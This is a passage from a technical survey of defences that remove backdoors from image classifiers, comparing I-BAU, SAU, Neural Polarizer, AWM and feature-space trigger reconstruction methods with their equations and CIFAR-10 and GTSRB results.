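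I-BAU took more than 200 rounds to remove all seven triggers from the CIFAR-10 network. If each round took as long as in the single-trigger tests, the total would be over 20 minutes, and I-BAU would lose its speed advantage. It removed the two Trojan triggers first. Zeng and colleagues think the search found these more easily because the attacker had optimised them to activate the network strongly.

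The formulation covers only triggers that add the same pattern to every image, but I-BAU also worked on four attacks whose triggers do not. It reduced the ASR from 99.62% to 10.80% for WaNet and from 99.20% to 9.58% for the input-aware attack, while lowering accuracy by less than two percentage points. In another attack, the trigger replaced the entire image with a picture of Hello Kitty. After three rounds of I-BAU, the network no longer assigned this picture to the target class.

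The fourth attack, Hidden Trigger, disguises its poisoned training images with an optimised perturbation. I-BAU took 20 rounds to reduce the attack success rate from 89.00% to 11.10%, and accuracy rose from 73.41% to 84.58%.

Zeng and colleagues have no theory for why I-BAU works in these cases. They did not compare it with ordinary fine-tuning here, so some of the improvement may come from further training. Other teams have found that methods that fine-tune on clean data can also remove WaNet backdoors.

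### Shared Adversarial Unlearning

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, object that I-BAU offers no guarantee against triggers that differ from image to image. The simplest remedy is to give each image its own perturbation, as in ordinary adversarial training, but this lowers accuracy because the network must learn to resist a huge number of perturbations unrelated to the backdoor.

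The SAU method concentrates on shared adversarial examples, which are altered images that the original backdoored network and the network being repaired both give the same wrong label. Suppose the attacker's trigger makes the original network classify a frog as a bird. If the trigger still works after the repair, both networks will classify the triggered frog as a bird. A perturbation that makes one network output "bird" and the other "cat" therefore cannot be a surviving trigger of this kind.

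Wei and colleagues express this as a chain of bounds,

$$R_{\text{bd}}\le R_{\text{sub}}\le R_{\text{adv}}.$$

$R_{\text{bd}}$ is the share of images from other classes that the trigger sends to the target class in the repaired network. $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of those images on which some allowed perturbation causes any error. $R_{\text{sub}}$ lies between the two. It counts only shared errors for images on which the trigger worked in the original network, and every error for the rest. Lowering $R_{\text{sub}}$ therefore limits the backdoor without requiring the network to resist every allowed perturbation.

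A defender doesn't know which images the trigger worked on, so SAU counts only shared errors on every clean image. This means the bound no longer strictly holds, but the difference should be small if the original ASR was close to 100%.

For each clean image $x$, the inner search looks for a perturbation that makes both networks wrong and their predicted probabilities similar. Let $\tilde x$ be the perturbed image and $\tilde y$ the original network's answer. If $\tilde y$ is wrong, the outer step lowers

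$$-\log\big(1-p_{\tilde y}(\tilde x;\theta)\big),$$

where $p_{\tilde y}$ is the probability the repaired network gives to that answer. An ordinary loss on clean images keeps accuracy up. SAU simply alternates between the two steps and does not use a hypergradient.

Wei and colleagues tested SAU with a 10% poison rate and 5% of the training data as the clean set. Their ASR figures exclude target-class images. On CIFAR-10, the ASR after SAU was 6.14% for Blend and 4.18% for Smooth, compared with 13.99% and 21.83% after I-BAU. On Tiny ImageNet, SAU brought the ASR below 1% for BadNets, Blend, Smooth and the input-aware attack, while accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points.

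A network can have a low ASR and still misclassify triggered images, because the outer loss only pushes it away from the old wrong label. After SAU, the network classified 64.89% of the Blend images on CIFAR-10 correctly, assigned 6.14% to the target class, and assigned the other 29% to different wrong classes.

Experiments on Tiny ImageNet tested SAU's search and loss separately. With SAU's search and an ordinary adversarial training loss, the ASR stayed below 2%, but accuracy fell to about 37%, compared with 51% for the full method. With an ordinary search and SAU's loss, accuracy was about 53%, but the ASR was between 29% and 69%. The search for shared examples therefore removes the backdoor, and SAU's loss protects accuracy.

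SAU removed WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed to remove it on Tiny ImageNet. In these tests, the search could change each colour value by at most 0.2. The largest change that WaNet's warp made to any value averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10 but 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet. Giving each image its own perturbation does not help if the trigger exceeds the search's limit.

### Neural Polarizer

I-BAU and SAU may change every weight in the network. *Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps all the original weights fixed and trains one extra layer. It is named after the optical filter that blocks some light waves and lets others through. Several of the same researchers also developed FT-SAM and SAU.

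The new layer is a 1 × 1 convolution followed by batch normalisation. At each position in the image, it replaces every channel with a weighted mixture of all the channels, so it can weaken the combinations that carry the trigger. In a layer with 512 channels, the convolution has about 262,000 weights, compared with roughly 11 million in an entire ResNet-18. The layer starts as an identity function, passing its input through unchanged. It works best deep in the network, and placing it early lowers accuracy.

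I-BAU avoids guessing the target class, but Neural Polarizer makes a separate guess for each image. It takes the wrong class $y'$ to which the network gives the highest score, and searches for a small perturbation $\delta^*$ that pushes the image towards that class. It then updates the layer's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L_{\text{clean}}(x_i,y_i)+0.4\,L_{\text{asr}}(x_i+\delta_i^*,y_i')+0.4\,L_{\text{bce}}(x_i+\delta_i^*,y_i)\Big].$$

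The first term preserves accuracy on the $N$ clean images. The second penalises the guessed class on perturbed images, and the third, which has no counterpart in SAU, rewards the correct class.

On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data, Zhu and colleagues' Neural Polarizer reduced the average ASR over eight attacks from 95.17% to 1.62%, while accuracy fell from 92.95% to 90.75%. I-BAU left an average ASR of 6.11% and an accuracy of 88.95%. Neural Polarizer also did better against four all-to-all attacks, with ASRs of 1.29% to 6.24%, compared with 5.37% to 33.33% for I-BAU. With only 50 clean images, Neural Polarizer kept the ASR below 11% in all three attacks tested.

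They also tested an attacker who expects this kind of defence and uses adversarial training while planting the backdoor. In four networks attacked this way, the ASR was at most 5.22% after Neural Polarizer and between 24.54% and 94.30% after I-BAU.

Guessing the target class improved the defense in tests by Zhu and colleagues. When they used one shared perturbation that only raised the loss on the correct label, as I-BAU does, the average ASR over six attacks was 30%. Using a separate perturbation for each image reduced it to 8%, and aiming each one at a guessed class reduced it to 2%. When they gave the defender the true target class, a single shared perturbation worked as well as separate ones. I-BAU's main weakness may therefore be that its search does not target a class, rather than that it uses one perturbation for all images. However, they trained only the added layer and used no hypergradient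 in these comparisons, so they did not test I-BAU itself.

Neural Polarizer took 55 seconds to run 50 epochs on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, about as long as I-BAU took to run 5. But Neural Polarizer leaves the backdoor in the original weights, so removing the layer it adds restores the backdoored network.

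## Adversarial Weight Masking: reconstructing a trigger and shrinking the weights it uses

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) needs no trigger, but it needs enough clean images to find the right neurons and a network large enough to work without them. Chai and Chen designed Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM) for defenders who have neither. AWM searches for a trigger instead of perturbing the neurons, and it gives each weight its own mask. In their tests, it removed backdoors with only one clean image per class, though accuracy fell considerably.

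### Two failures of neuron pruning

Wu and Wang found that a backdoored network tends to predict the attacker's target class when ANP perturbs its neurons. Chai and Chen repeated this on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, using less and less clean data. With plenty of images, the perturbed network predicted the target class far more often than any other. With ten images, its predictions were spread almost evenly over the ten classes. The perturbation still caused errors, but no longer through the backdoor, so it provided little information about which neurons to prune. One likely reason is that ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons to perturb, and there are many ways to make it misclassify ten images. After pruning, the network had a clean accuracy of 60.35% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 32.83%.

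ANP also failed on a small VGG network with six convolutional layers, the design Zeng and colleagues used to test I-BAU. Again, perturbing the neurons did not bring out the target class. Pruning also reduced accuracy more, because ANP removes whole channels from a network with batch normalisation, and this one has only 448. Each channel carries information needed for ordinary images. With 5,000 clean images, ANP removed the BadNets backdoor but lowered accuracy from 85.98% to 77.34%. With 50 images, accuracy fell to 49.81%. Chai and Chen tried a range of pruning thresholds and found it hard to get both a low ASR and good accuracy.

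### Building the objective

AWM's mask has one value between 0 and 1 for each weight. ANP rounds its masks to 0 or 1 at the end, but AWM keeps the intermediate values, which is why Chai and Chen call the mask "soft". AWM can therefore remove or weaken some of the weights in a channel that serves both the backdoor and ordinary recognition, and keep the rest. The defender also doesn't have to choose a pruning threshold.

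Let $\theta$ hold the network's $d$ weights and $m$ the $d$ mask values, so that $f_{m\odot\theta}$ is the masked network. The first term of the objective is the ordinary loss on the $n$ clean images:

$$L_{\text{clean}}(m)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_{m\odot\theta}(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

This term protects accuracy. It does nothing about the backdoor, because the backdoored network already classifies clean images well. The second term is the loss under the worst pattern $\delta$ that a search can find:

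$$L_{\text{trig}}(m)=\max_{\|\delta\|_1\le\tau}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_{m\odot\theta}(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

As in I-BAU, the search adds the same pattern to every image and doesn't require knowing the target class, but the limit $\tau$ applies to the pattern's L1 norm instead of the L2 norm that I-BAU uses.

The last term is a penalty on the L1 norm of the mask, which is simply the sum of the mask values, since none of them is negative. It pulls every mask towards 0 unless one of the other terms pulls back. The full objective is

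$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^d}\Big[\alpha L_{\text{clean}}(m)+\beta L_{\text{trig}}(m)+\gamma\|m\|_1\Big],$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the three.

AWM can shrink a weight but cannot enlarge it or reverse its sign. Fine-tuning can do both, which gives it many more ways to fit a handful of images while damaging everything else the network has learned. This limit on AWM may be why it works with so little data. Wu and Wang attribute ANP's ability to work with little data to its small number of masks, but that explanation does not apply to AWM, which has about 11 million masks for ResNet-18.

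### The algorithm

All masks start at 1. In each epoch, AWM

1. sets $\delta$ to zero;
2. takes ten gradient steps that raise the loss on the clean images with $\delta$ added;
3. scales the whole pattern down if its L1 norm exceeds $\tau$;
4. keeps $\delta$ fixed and takes ten gradient steps on the masks that lower the full objective, returning any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end.

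Each search therefore starts afresh on the network as currently masked. If $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the two learning rates and $J$ is the full objective with $\delta$ held fixed, the updates are

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\eta_1\nabla_\delta L_{\text{trig}},\qquad m\leftarrow m-\eta_2\nabla_m J,$$

where the first gradient is that of the loss inside the maximum.

The algorithm printed in the paper has both signs reversed, and the version that Chai and Chen published at the NeurIPS conference still has this error. A program that followed the printed algorithm would search for a harmless pattern and then adjust the masks to make the network worse. The repaired networks kept most of their accuracy, so the experiments almost certainly used the correct signs.

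The default settings are $\alpha=0.9$, $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma=10^{-8}$ and $\tau=1000$. The learning rate is 10 for the pattern and 0.01 for the masks, falling to 0.001 after 50 epochs. In the tests with one image per class, AWM ran for 100 epochs, or 1,000 mask updates. AWM alternates between search and repair and does not use I-BAU's hypergradient.

The penalty adds only 0.11 to the loss when all 11 million masks are at 1. AWM updates the masks with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent average size, so even the penalty's very small gradient can move a mask if the rest of the loss has no effect on it.

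### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the network computes the score

$$s=2\,m_1x_1-5\,m_2x_2.$$

A positive score gives the correct label, and a negative score gives the attacker's label. The first pixel holds the real evidence, and the attacker puts the trigger in the second. The only clean image is $(1,0)$, both masks start at 1, and $\tau=1$.

The clean score is 2. Lowering $x_1$ by 1 would bring the score to 0, and raising $x_2$ by 1 would bring it to −3, so the search raises $x_2$. On the perturbed image $(1,1)$, the score is $2m_1-5m_2$, so the update could reduce the loss by raising $m_1$ or lowering $m_2$. Since $m_1$ is already at its maximum, the update only lowers $m_2$, which shrinks the weight that the trigger uses and leaves the useful weight unchanged.

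When $m_2$ reaches 0.4, raising $x_2$ by 1 lowers the score by 2, the same amount as lowering $x_1$ does. Below 0.4, the search lowers $x_1$ instead, which makes the perturbed image $(0,0)$. That image's score is 0 whatever the masks are, so the trigger term no longer affects $m_2$. The clean term doesn't affect it either, because $x_2$ is 0 in the clean image. From then on, only the penalty shrinks $m_2$.

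The backdoor is still there, however. If the attacker raises $x_2$ by 2 instead of 1, the score at $m_2=0.4$ is $2-5\times0.4\times2=-2$, and the attack succeeds. This stronger trigger fails only once the penalty brings $m_2$ below 0.2. With Blend, for example, an attacker can strengthen the trigger by mixing more of it into the input at test time.

The example assumes the search finds the worst pattern exactly. AWM's search instead follows the gradient and then scales down the result, which spreads the change over both pixels. At the start it would lower $x_1$ by 2/7 and raise $x_2$ by 5/7, for a score of about −2.1 rather than −3. This pattern is less harmful, but it always includes some of $x_2$, so the update keeps shrinking $m_2$ below 0.4 as well, which gives a better repair in this example than the exact search does.

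### Results from 5,000 images down to ten

Chai and Chen's main tests used CIFAR-10 networks trained with a 5% poison rate. They count target-class images when measuring ASR, so a perfect repair would still leave an ASR of about 10%. The table shows clean accuracy and then ASR for the ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. Before repair, its clean accuracy was 87.83% and its ASR was 97.90%.

| Clean images | ANP | I-BAU | AWM |
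|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 85.56% / 10.18% | 86.41% / 11.26% | 86.94% / 10.46% |
| 500 | 83.39% / 11.15% | 84.88% / 35.61% | 83.56% / 12.11% |
| 200 | 83.52% / 11.53% | 82.38% / 83.89% | 84.26% / 10.90% |
| 100 | 81.48% / 11.42% | 78.80% / 97.82% | 83.57% / 11.10% |
| 50 | 81.09% / 11.21% | 73.84% / 98.92% | 80.46% / 11.42% |
| 10 | 60.35% / 32.83% | 60.18% / 97.33% | 76.46% / 8.98% |

With 5,000 images, I-BAU, ANP and AWM perform about equally well. I-BAU starts to fail at 500. ANP does about as well as AWM down to 50 images, and AWM is clearly better only with ten, one for each class. For other triggers, AWM is clearly better even with more images. Against Trojan Watermark with 5,000 images, the ASR was still 38.48% after ANP, compared with 12.92% after AWM.

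I-BAU does much worse here than in Zeng and colleagues' tests, where it removed a backdoor from the small VGG network with 100 images. Chai and Chen also found I-BAU more effective on that network than on ResNet-18, but with 100 images it still left an ASR of 33.62% for BadNets. I-BAU is sensitive to its learning rate and the number of rounds, so different settings could explain some of the disagreement.

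Chai and Chen also tested the defenses with ten images against four other attacks on ResNet-18: Trojan Square, Trojan Watermark, and the invisible l0-inv and l2-inv triggers. AWM reduced the ASR to between 8.66% and 10.68%, about the rate expected of a clean network. I-BAU left the ASR at 89% or higher against all four attacks, and ANP succeeded only against Trojan Square.

AWM's repair still lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points for BadNets, which nearly doubled the network's error rate. Across all five attacks, the average loss was 13 points, and the largest was 18, for l0-inv. Chai and Chen describe the drop as minimal, which is fair only in comparison with the other two methods. Many defenders would not deploy a classifier that had lost this much accuracy, especially if they didn't know whether the original network had a backdoor.

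Accuracy fell less on GTSRB, where one image per class means 43 images. On ResNet-18, AWM lowered accuracy from about 98.6% to between 93.25% and 96.91% for the five single-target attacks. ANP kept slightly more accuracy than AWM on these networks, but it left an ASR of 46.52% for Trojan Watermark, compared with 6.74% for AWM. AWM lowered accuracy by 11 points against an all-to-all attack.

### Where AWM does worse

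Two compact networks, ShuffleNet V2 and MobileNet V2, lost more accuracy than ResNet-18. On MobileNet, with one image per class, AWM lowered accuracy from 88.83% to 67.87% for Blend, from 87.70% to 66.68% for a clean-label attack and from 93.78% to 74.29% for WaNet. On ShuffleNet, accuracy fell by 13 to 15 points. ANP usually did worse than AWM, although its accuracy was one point higher against WaNet on MobileNet. The gap between ANP and AWM was somewhat narrower on these networks than on the small VGG network, which has fewer layers, so Chai and Chen suspect that neuron pruning depends more on a network's depth than on its number of parameters.

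For Blend on MobileNet, the final ASR was 2.10%, well below the 10% of a clean network. The repaired network therefore recognised at most about a fifth of the target-class images with the blended trigger.

The all-to-all version of WaNet probably partly survived the repair. Its ASR on MobileNet was 13.38% afterward, which Chai and Chen count as a success because it is below their limit of 15%. That limit assumes a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, a clean network with the same accuracy (80.97%) would have an ASR of only about 2%.

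AWM failed against l0-inv on the small VGG network when it had 500 or fewer clean images. The ASR was 12.88% with 5,000 images, but 20.54% with 500, 33.74% with 200, 24.58% with 100 and 45.36% with 50. At 500 images, I-BAU removed the backdoor and kept accuracy five points higher than AWM did. With less data, I-BAU also failed, leaving an ASR of at least 78%.

### What each part contributes

Chai and Chen turned ANP into AWM one change at a time. They first gave every weight a soft mask but kept ANP's method of perturbing the network itself. They then replaced that perturbation with the trigger search, and finally added the penalty on the mask. The table shows their results, averaged over the five attacks, on ResNet-18 with ten clean images.

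| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 60.5% | 36.5% |
| Soft mask on every weight | 66.8% | 12.4% |
| Soft mask and trigger search | 75.7% | 11.8% |
| Full AWM (with the penalty) | 75.1% | 9.8% |

The soft masks, which involve no trigger search, account for most of the fall in ASR. Adding the search lowers the average ASR by less than one more point but raises average accuracy by nine, with gains of 6 to 14 points across the five attacks. It is surprising that the search mainly helps accuracy, since the method is built around reconstructing a trigger. The search has a larger effect on ASR for Trojan Watermark, reducing it from 17.88% to 7.54%.

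A plausible explanation for the gain in accuracy is that a perturbation of the weights can attack any of them, including those the network needs for ordinary images, so the masks shrink useful weights along with the backdoor's. A pattern of 3,072 pixel values has fewer ways to cause damage, and activating a backdoor is an easy one. The advantage disappears with more data. With 500 images, the trigger search changed accuracy by little more than two points for any attack, sometimes lowering it.

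The experiment doesn't show which property of the soft masks matters, because the first step changes several things at once: the masks apply to single weights instead of whole channels, keep their intermediate values, and no longer act on the batch normalisation scale. Chai and Chen also didn't try the trigger search with ANP's neuron masks. That combination might have lowered the ASR just as far.

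Small differences in the table may not mean much either. Chai and Chen tested AWM without the penalty in two comparisons, with the same objective in both. With ten images and a BadNets backdoor, accuracy was 80.38% in one and 66.32% in the other. Full AWM reached 76.46%, so the penalty seems to lower accuracy by about four points in the first comparison and raise it by about ten in the second. ANP's accuracy in the same setting also differs between two of their tables, 60.35% in one and 53.26% in the other. With only ten training images, results could depend heavily on which images the defender has.

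### Choosing the size of the trigger

The defender has to set $\tau$ without knowing the trigger. If $\tau$ is too small, the search cannot find a pattern that activates the backdoor. If it is too large, the masks have to protect the network against patterns that change an image beyond recognition, which lowers accuracy.

Chai and Chen tried values of $\tau$ from 10 to 3,000 on four attacks. As $\tau$ grew, accuracy fell steadily, while the ASR dropped quickly and then levelled off or rose slightly. The search tends to find patterns at or near the limit, so a high limit takes it further from the attacker's trigger. With a perfect search, raising the limit should never weaken the protection, because every pattern allowed before would still be allowed.

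The default limit of 1,000 is very loose for a 32 × 32 image. A trigger at that limit, spread evenly, would change each of the 3,072 colour values by about a third of the full range. The Trojan Watermark trigger has an L1 norm of only about 115. A limit of 3,000 barely restricts the trigger. Chai and Chen consider any value between 50 and 1,000 fairly safe and recommend a small one, scaled in proportion for images of other sizes.

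The published code, *AWM* (2022), follows this advice. Its example for ten CIFAR-10 images sets $\tau$ to 100 and $\alpha$ to 0.99 instead of the paper's defaults of 1,000 and 0.9. Using the defaults with so few images might therefore give different results from those in the table.

Some limit on the size of the trigger pattern is necessary. Without one, the ASR for l0-inv with 200 clean images was 46.85%, compared with 17.79% for full AWM. The choice of norm matters less, as Chai and Chen got similar, though less stable, results when they limited the L2 norm instead. One reason for the similarity may be that AWM enforces the L1 limit by scaling the whole pattern down, which keeps its shape. A strict projection onto the L1 limit would set many small values to zero and leave a compact pattern, more like a patch.

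### Does the pattern have to look like the trigger?

Chai and Chen write that the search finds patterns that are "highly likely to be the actual triggers", or others with a similar effect. They also acknowledge that, strictly speaking, it looks only for a universal perturbation, which clean networks also have. Their abstract on the conference website uses the more cautious phrase "non-robust perturbation patterns" where the paper has "trigger patterns". They judge the search by the repaired network, not by how closely its patterns match the real triggers.

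The reconstructed pattern should not need to match the real trigger closely. The update shrinks the weights through which the pattern causes errors, so the repair works if the real trigger depends on the same weights. For example, no fixed pattern can reproduce WaNet's warp, yet AWM reduced WaNet's attack success rate from 99.22% to 7.49% on ShuffleNet with one image per class.

A reconstructed trigger that looks different from the attacker's can still be a problem. When Neural Cleanse used one to prune the Trojan Square network, the attacker's trigger kept working. AWM is less prone to this problem because it searches for a trigger again in every epoch. Once the masks have blocked one pattern, the next search must find another, and a later search may find one that uses some of the same weights as the attacker's trigger. In the two-pixel example, however, an exact search moved to the ordinary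 evidence while a strong trigger still worked.

To see where masks are needed, Chai and Chen also masked one layer of the small VGG network at a time, using 100 clean images, and compared the results with masking all six layers.

| Masked layer | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 95.15% | 5.38% |
| 1 | 93.75% | 3.34% |
| 2 | 96.27% | 7.25% |
| 3 | 96.54% | 9.60% |
| 4 | 96.98% | 23.71% |
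| 5 | 97.65% | 47.83% |
| 6 | 97.37% | 60.19% |

According to the text, these networks were trained on CIFAR-10, but the result for all six layers is identical to the one reported for an all-to-all attack on GTSRB, so the figures almost certainly come from that test. The first layer has only 864 weights, and masking them alone lowered the ASR more than masking every layer. Its filters take the pixels as direct input, so a few of them may detect the trigger. Fine-Pruning and Neural Polarizer both work near the end of the network, and this result suggests the best place to intervene depends on the method.

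### Tests by another group

One team has compared AWM with newer methods in two papers. In *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) ask whether soft masks need a trigger search. Their method, NFT, learns one soft mask per neuron and trains on MixUp images, each a weighted blend of two clean images with the labels blended in the same proportion. Its penalty keeps the masks close to 1, whereas AWM's pulls them towards 0. Karim and colleagues argue that AWM's penalty helps to remove the backdoor but reduces accuracy too much.

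In tests with 500 clean images and 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, AWM lowered the ASR by an average of 91.21 points and accuracy by 3.71. NFT lowered the ASR by 95.56 points and accuracy by 1.81, and it took 28.4 seconds, compared with 112.5 for AWM. AWM's worst result was an ASR of 36.12% for an attack whose trigger combines ordinary image features. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, AWM lowered the ASR by 90.01 points and accuracy by 4.72, so its results carry over to larger images.

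After NFT with ten images, three attacks had an ASR of 5–7% and accuracy was 80–82%. Karim and colleagues report that AWM did worse. Leaving out the MixUp images raised NFT's ASR by only about six points. This fits Chai and Chen's comparison, in which soft masks accounted for most of the backdoor's removal. But Wu and Wang had found that ANP's masks barely changed without a perturbation, so details such as the limits on the masks and the length of training probably matter too.

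In the same group's second paper, *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) poisoned between a quarter and half of the CIFAR-10 training data, far more than the 5% in most of Chai and Chen's tests.

| Attack | ASR after AWM, 25% poisoned | 35% poisoned | 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7.81% | 16.35% | 29.80% |
| Blend | 29.96% | 47.02% | 86.29% |
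| Trojan | 11.96% | 63.99% | 89.83% |

FT-SAM kept the ASR below 6% in all nine settings, although it usually lost more accuracy than AWM. In Min and colleagues' tests, high poison rates made backdoors easier to remove by fine-tuning, but they made backdoors harder for AWM to remove. This weakness matters most to people who download models, because an attacker who trains the network can poison as much of the data as they like. It matters less to people who train their own models on collected data, because they could easily notice such a large share of bad labels.

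The exact figures in these two papers may be unreliable. For AWM on the BadNets network, both report an accuracy of 87.85%, but one reports an ASR of 5.72% and the other 9.72%. They also report identical figures for how often their two different methods restore the correct label, so one of those rows is probably a copying error. The general finding that AWM performs poorly at high poison rates does not depend on differences this small.

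### Several triggers, and what remains untested

AWM searches for only one pattern at a time, so an attacker might try planting several triggers. Chai and Chen tested AWM on a ShuffleNet with three triggers (BadNets, Trojan Watermark and l2-inv). With 500 clean images, AWM brought the ASR of each to between 8.19% and 13.16%, and accuracy fell from 84.86% to 77.02%. With one image per class, the ASRs were between 10.34% and 16.21%. Chai and Chen suggest that once the masks block the most prominent trigger, the next search finds another.

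The paper also reports a combined ASR, defined as the share of images on which any of the three triggers works. It was 8.47% after the repair with one image per class. By that definition it could not be lower than the 16.21% ASR for a single trigger, so it must measure something else, perhaps the ASR on images that carry all three triggers at once.

AWM worked less well when Karim and colleagues tested it on a mixture of BadNets, Blend and Trojan triggers. It left an ASR of 27.83% when poisoned samples made up 10% of the training data, and 40.08% when they made up half. FT-SAM left 2.75% and 5.76%. The results are compatible with Chai and Chen's because the triggers were different and the poison rate was at least twice as high, but AWM cannot be relied on to remove several triggers at once.

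Chai and Chen also note that AWM needs at least one clean image per class, so it can't help a defender who doesn't know what the training data looked like. They left open how the masks in different layers combine, and whether an attacker who knows the method's details could defeat it, for instance by making any repair ruin the network's accuracy.

It is also unclear whether the repair lasts. AWM shrinks many weights rather than removing them, so a little further training might restore them. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) examines this problem for ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, Feature Shift Tuning and a newer method that reconstructs triggers, but not for AWM.

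## Feature-space reconstruction: triggers that change with the input

I-BAU and AWM search for a single pattern to add to every image, although they also removed some backdoors whose triggers have no such pattern. Since 2022, several methods have instead searched for the trigger's effect on the network's features, which are the activations in its inner layers.

### Why one pattern is not enough

A warp might shift a row of four pixels one pixel to the left and repeat the last value. This turns 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 1, 1, raising the second pixel by 1, but it turns 1, 1, 0, 0 into 1, 0, 0, 0, lowering the second pixel by 1. No fixed pattern can make both changes, and they average to zero.

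A style change, such as an Instagram filter, also affects each image differently. If a filter replaces each value $x$ with $0.5x+0.3$, black pixels get lighter and white pixels get darker. Neural Cleanse's patch formula can express this filter with a mask value of 0.5 and a pattern value of 0.6 everywhere, but such a large mask would not look suspicious. The formula cannot express a warp, because it never moves colour from one pixel to another. The input-aware attack uses a generator to make a new trigger for each image, so its triggers share no recipe that a person could write down.

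The network still gives all these images the attacker's label, so its last layers must receive some evidence for that label. The network computes $f(x)=B(A(x))$, where $A$ produces the features up to the last convolutional layer and $B$ turns them into class scores. The trigger's effect on $A(x)$ may be similar across images even when its effect on the pixels is not. But features are harder to search than pixels because they have no natural scale, whereas pixels have a known range and an attacker wants the image to look normal.

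### FeatureRE and UNICORN

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) planted six kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 networks and used the real triggers to find the 3% of neurons that mattered most to each backdoor. Most triggered images activated these neurons to a similar degree, while clean images did not. This fits the fact that a trigger works whatever else is in the image.

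Their method, FeatureRE, therefore assumes that the backdoor activates when a small set of neurons takes certain fixed values, whatever the other neurons do. It pastes these values into the features of clean images, much as Neural Cleanse pastes a patch onto pixels:

$$\min_{F,\,m}\ L\big(B((1-m)\odot A(x)+m\odot t),\,y_t\big),\qquad t=\mathrm{mean}\big(m\odot A(F(x))\big).$$

Here $m$ selects the neurons, $t$ holds their values and $y_t$ is the candidate target class. $F$ is a network that turns a clean image into a triggered one. $t$ is the average of the features that $F$'s images produce, so the search is limited to changes that an attacker could make to an image. $F$ may alter each image only slightly, the selected features must vary little between altered images, and $m$ may cover at most 5% of the features. FeatureRE flags a class if pasting in the features makes the model assign more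 than 80% of images to that class.

FeatureRE repairs the network without training. It reverses the sign of the selected neurons' activations, so the values that activate the backdoor no longer reach $B$. With ten clean images per class, this reduced the average ASR from 96.76% to 0.26% on five networks with filter, WaNet or input-aware backdoors. Accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. I-BAU left an average ASR of 7.29% and reduced accuracy more.

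An attacker can break FeatureRE's assumption by adding a training penalty that ties the backdoor's features to ordinary ones. When Wang, Mei and colleagues did this, FeatureRE's accuracy in telling backdoored networks from clean ones fell from 98% to 65%. The backdoored network's accuracy on clean inputs also fell, from 94.34% to 87.36%.

*UNICORN* (2023), by four of the same five researchers, describes triggers more generally:

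$$x'=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot t\big).$$

The function $\phi$ maps the image into another space, and $\phi^{-1}$ maps the result back. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the ordinary one for patches. Other choices of $\phi$ describe warps, filters or a change in the number of colours. UNICORN assumes that in some space the trigger is a fixed pattern in a fixed place. It searches for this space along with the mask and pattern, and repeats the search for every class. According to Reese and colleagues, UNICORN's reconstructed triggers had an average ASR of 95.60%.

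Iwahana and colleagues apply the size argument of Neural Cleanse to features. For each class, they look for feature perturbations that make the model predict that class. They treat an unusually small L2 norm as the sign of a target class and use that class's perturbation in fine-tuning. Their method depends on the backdoor needing only a small change in feature space, even if the trigger covers the whole image.

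### BTI-DBF: separating the clean features first

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, found that for the input-aware attack, the images FeatureRE and UNICORN produced had very different features from genuinely triggered images. They attribute this to the methods searching for backdoor features first. A defender has clean images but no triggered ones, so they argue it should be easier to start by identifying the features that clean classification needs, then treat the rest as suspicious.

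Their method, BTI-DBF, learns a mask $m$ over the features, with values between 0 and 1:

$$\min_m\ L\big(B(A(x)\odot m),\,y\big)-L\big(B(A(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big).$$

The features inside the mask should give the correct label $y$, and those outside it should give a wrong one. The formula doesn't mention a target class, so one search is enough. BTI-DBF then trains a generator $G$ to alter images:

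$$\min_G\ \big\|(A(x)-A(G(x)))\odot m\big\|-\big\|(A(x)-A(G(x)))\odot(1-m)\big\|,\qquad \|x-G(x)\|\le\tau.$$

$G$ must keep the clean features unchanged and change the others as much as possible, while keeping $G(x)$ within a distance $\tau$ of the original image. The formula does not require the network to misclassify $G(x)$, so the reconstruction depends entirely on whether the mask has separated the two kinds of feature, which assumes that they can be separated.

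To repair the network, the defender fine-tunes it on clean images and their altered versions, all correctly labelled, and penalises differences between the features of the two images in each pair. The defender can then retrain the generator on the partly repaired network and repeat the fine-tuning.

### BAN's objection

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested BTI-DBF on 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks for each attack. BTI-DBF flagged 19 networks with input-aware backdoors and all 20 with Bpp, an attack that reduces the number of colours in an image. But it flagged only 5 with BadNets patches and none with Blend.

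Xu, Liu and colleagues trace this to the mask. BTI-DBF can lower its objective by setting nearly every mask value to 1, which leaves almost nothing outside the mask. On a BadNets network, the mask values added up to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192. When they added a penalty on the size of the mask, the total fell to 2,259, and the method flagged 18 BadNets networks and all 20 Blend networks.

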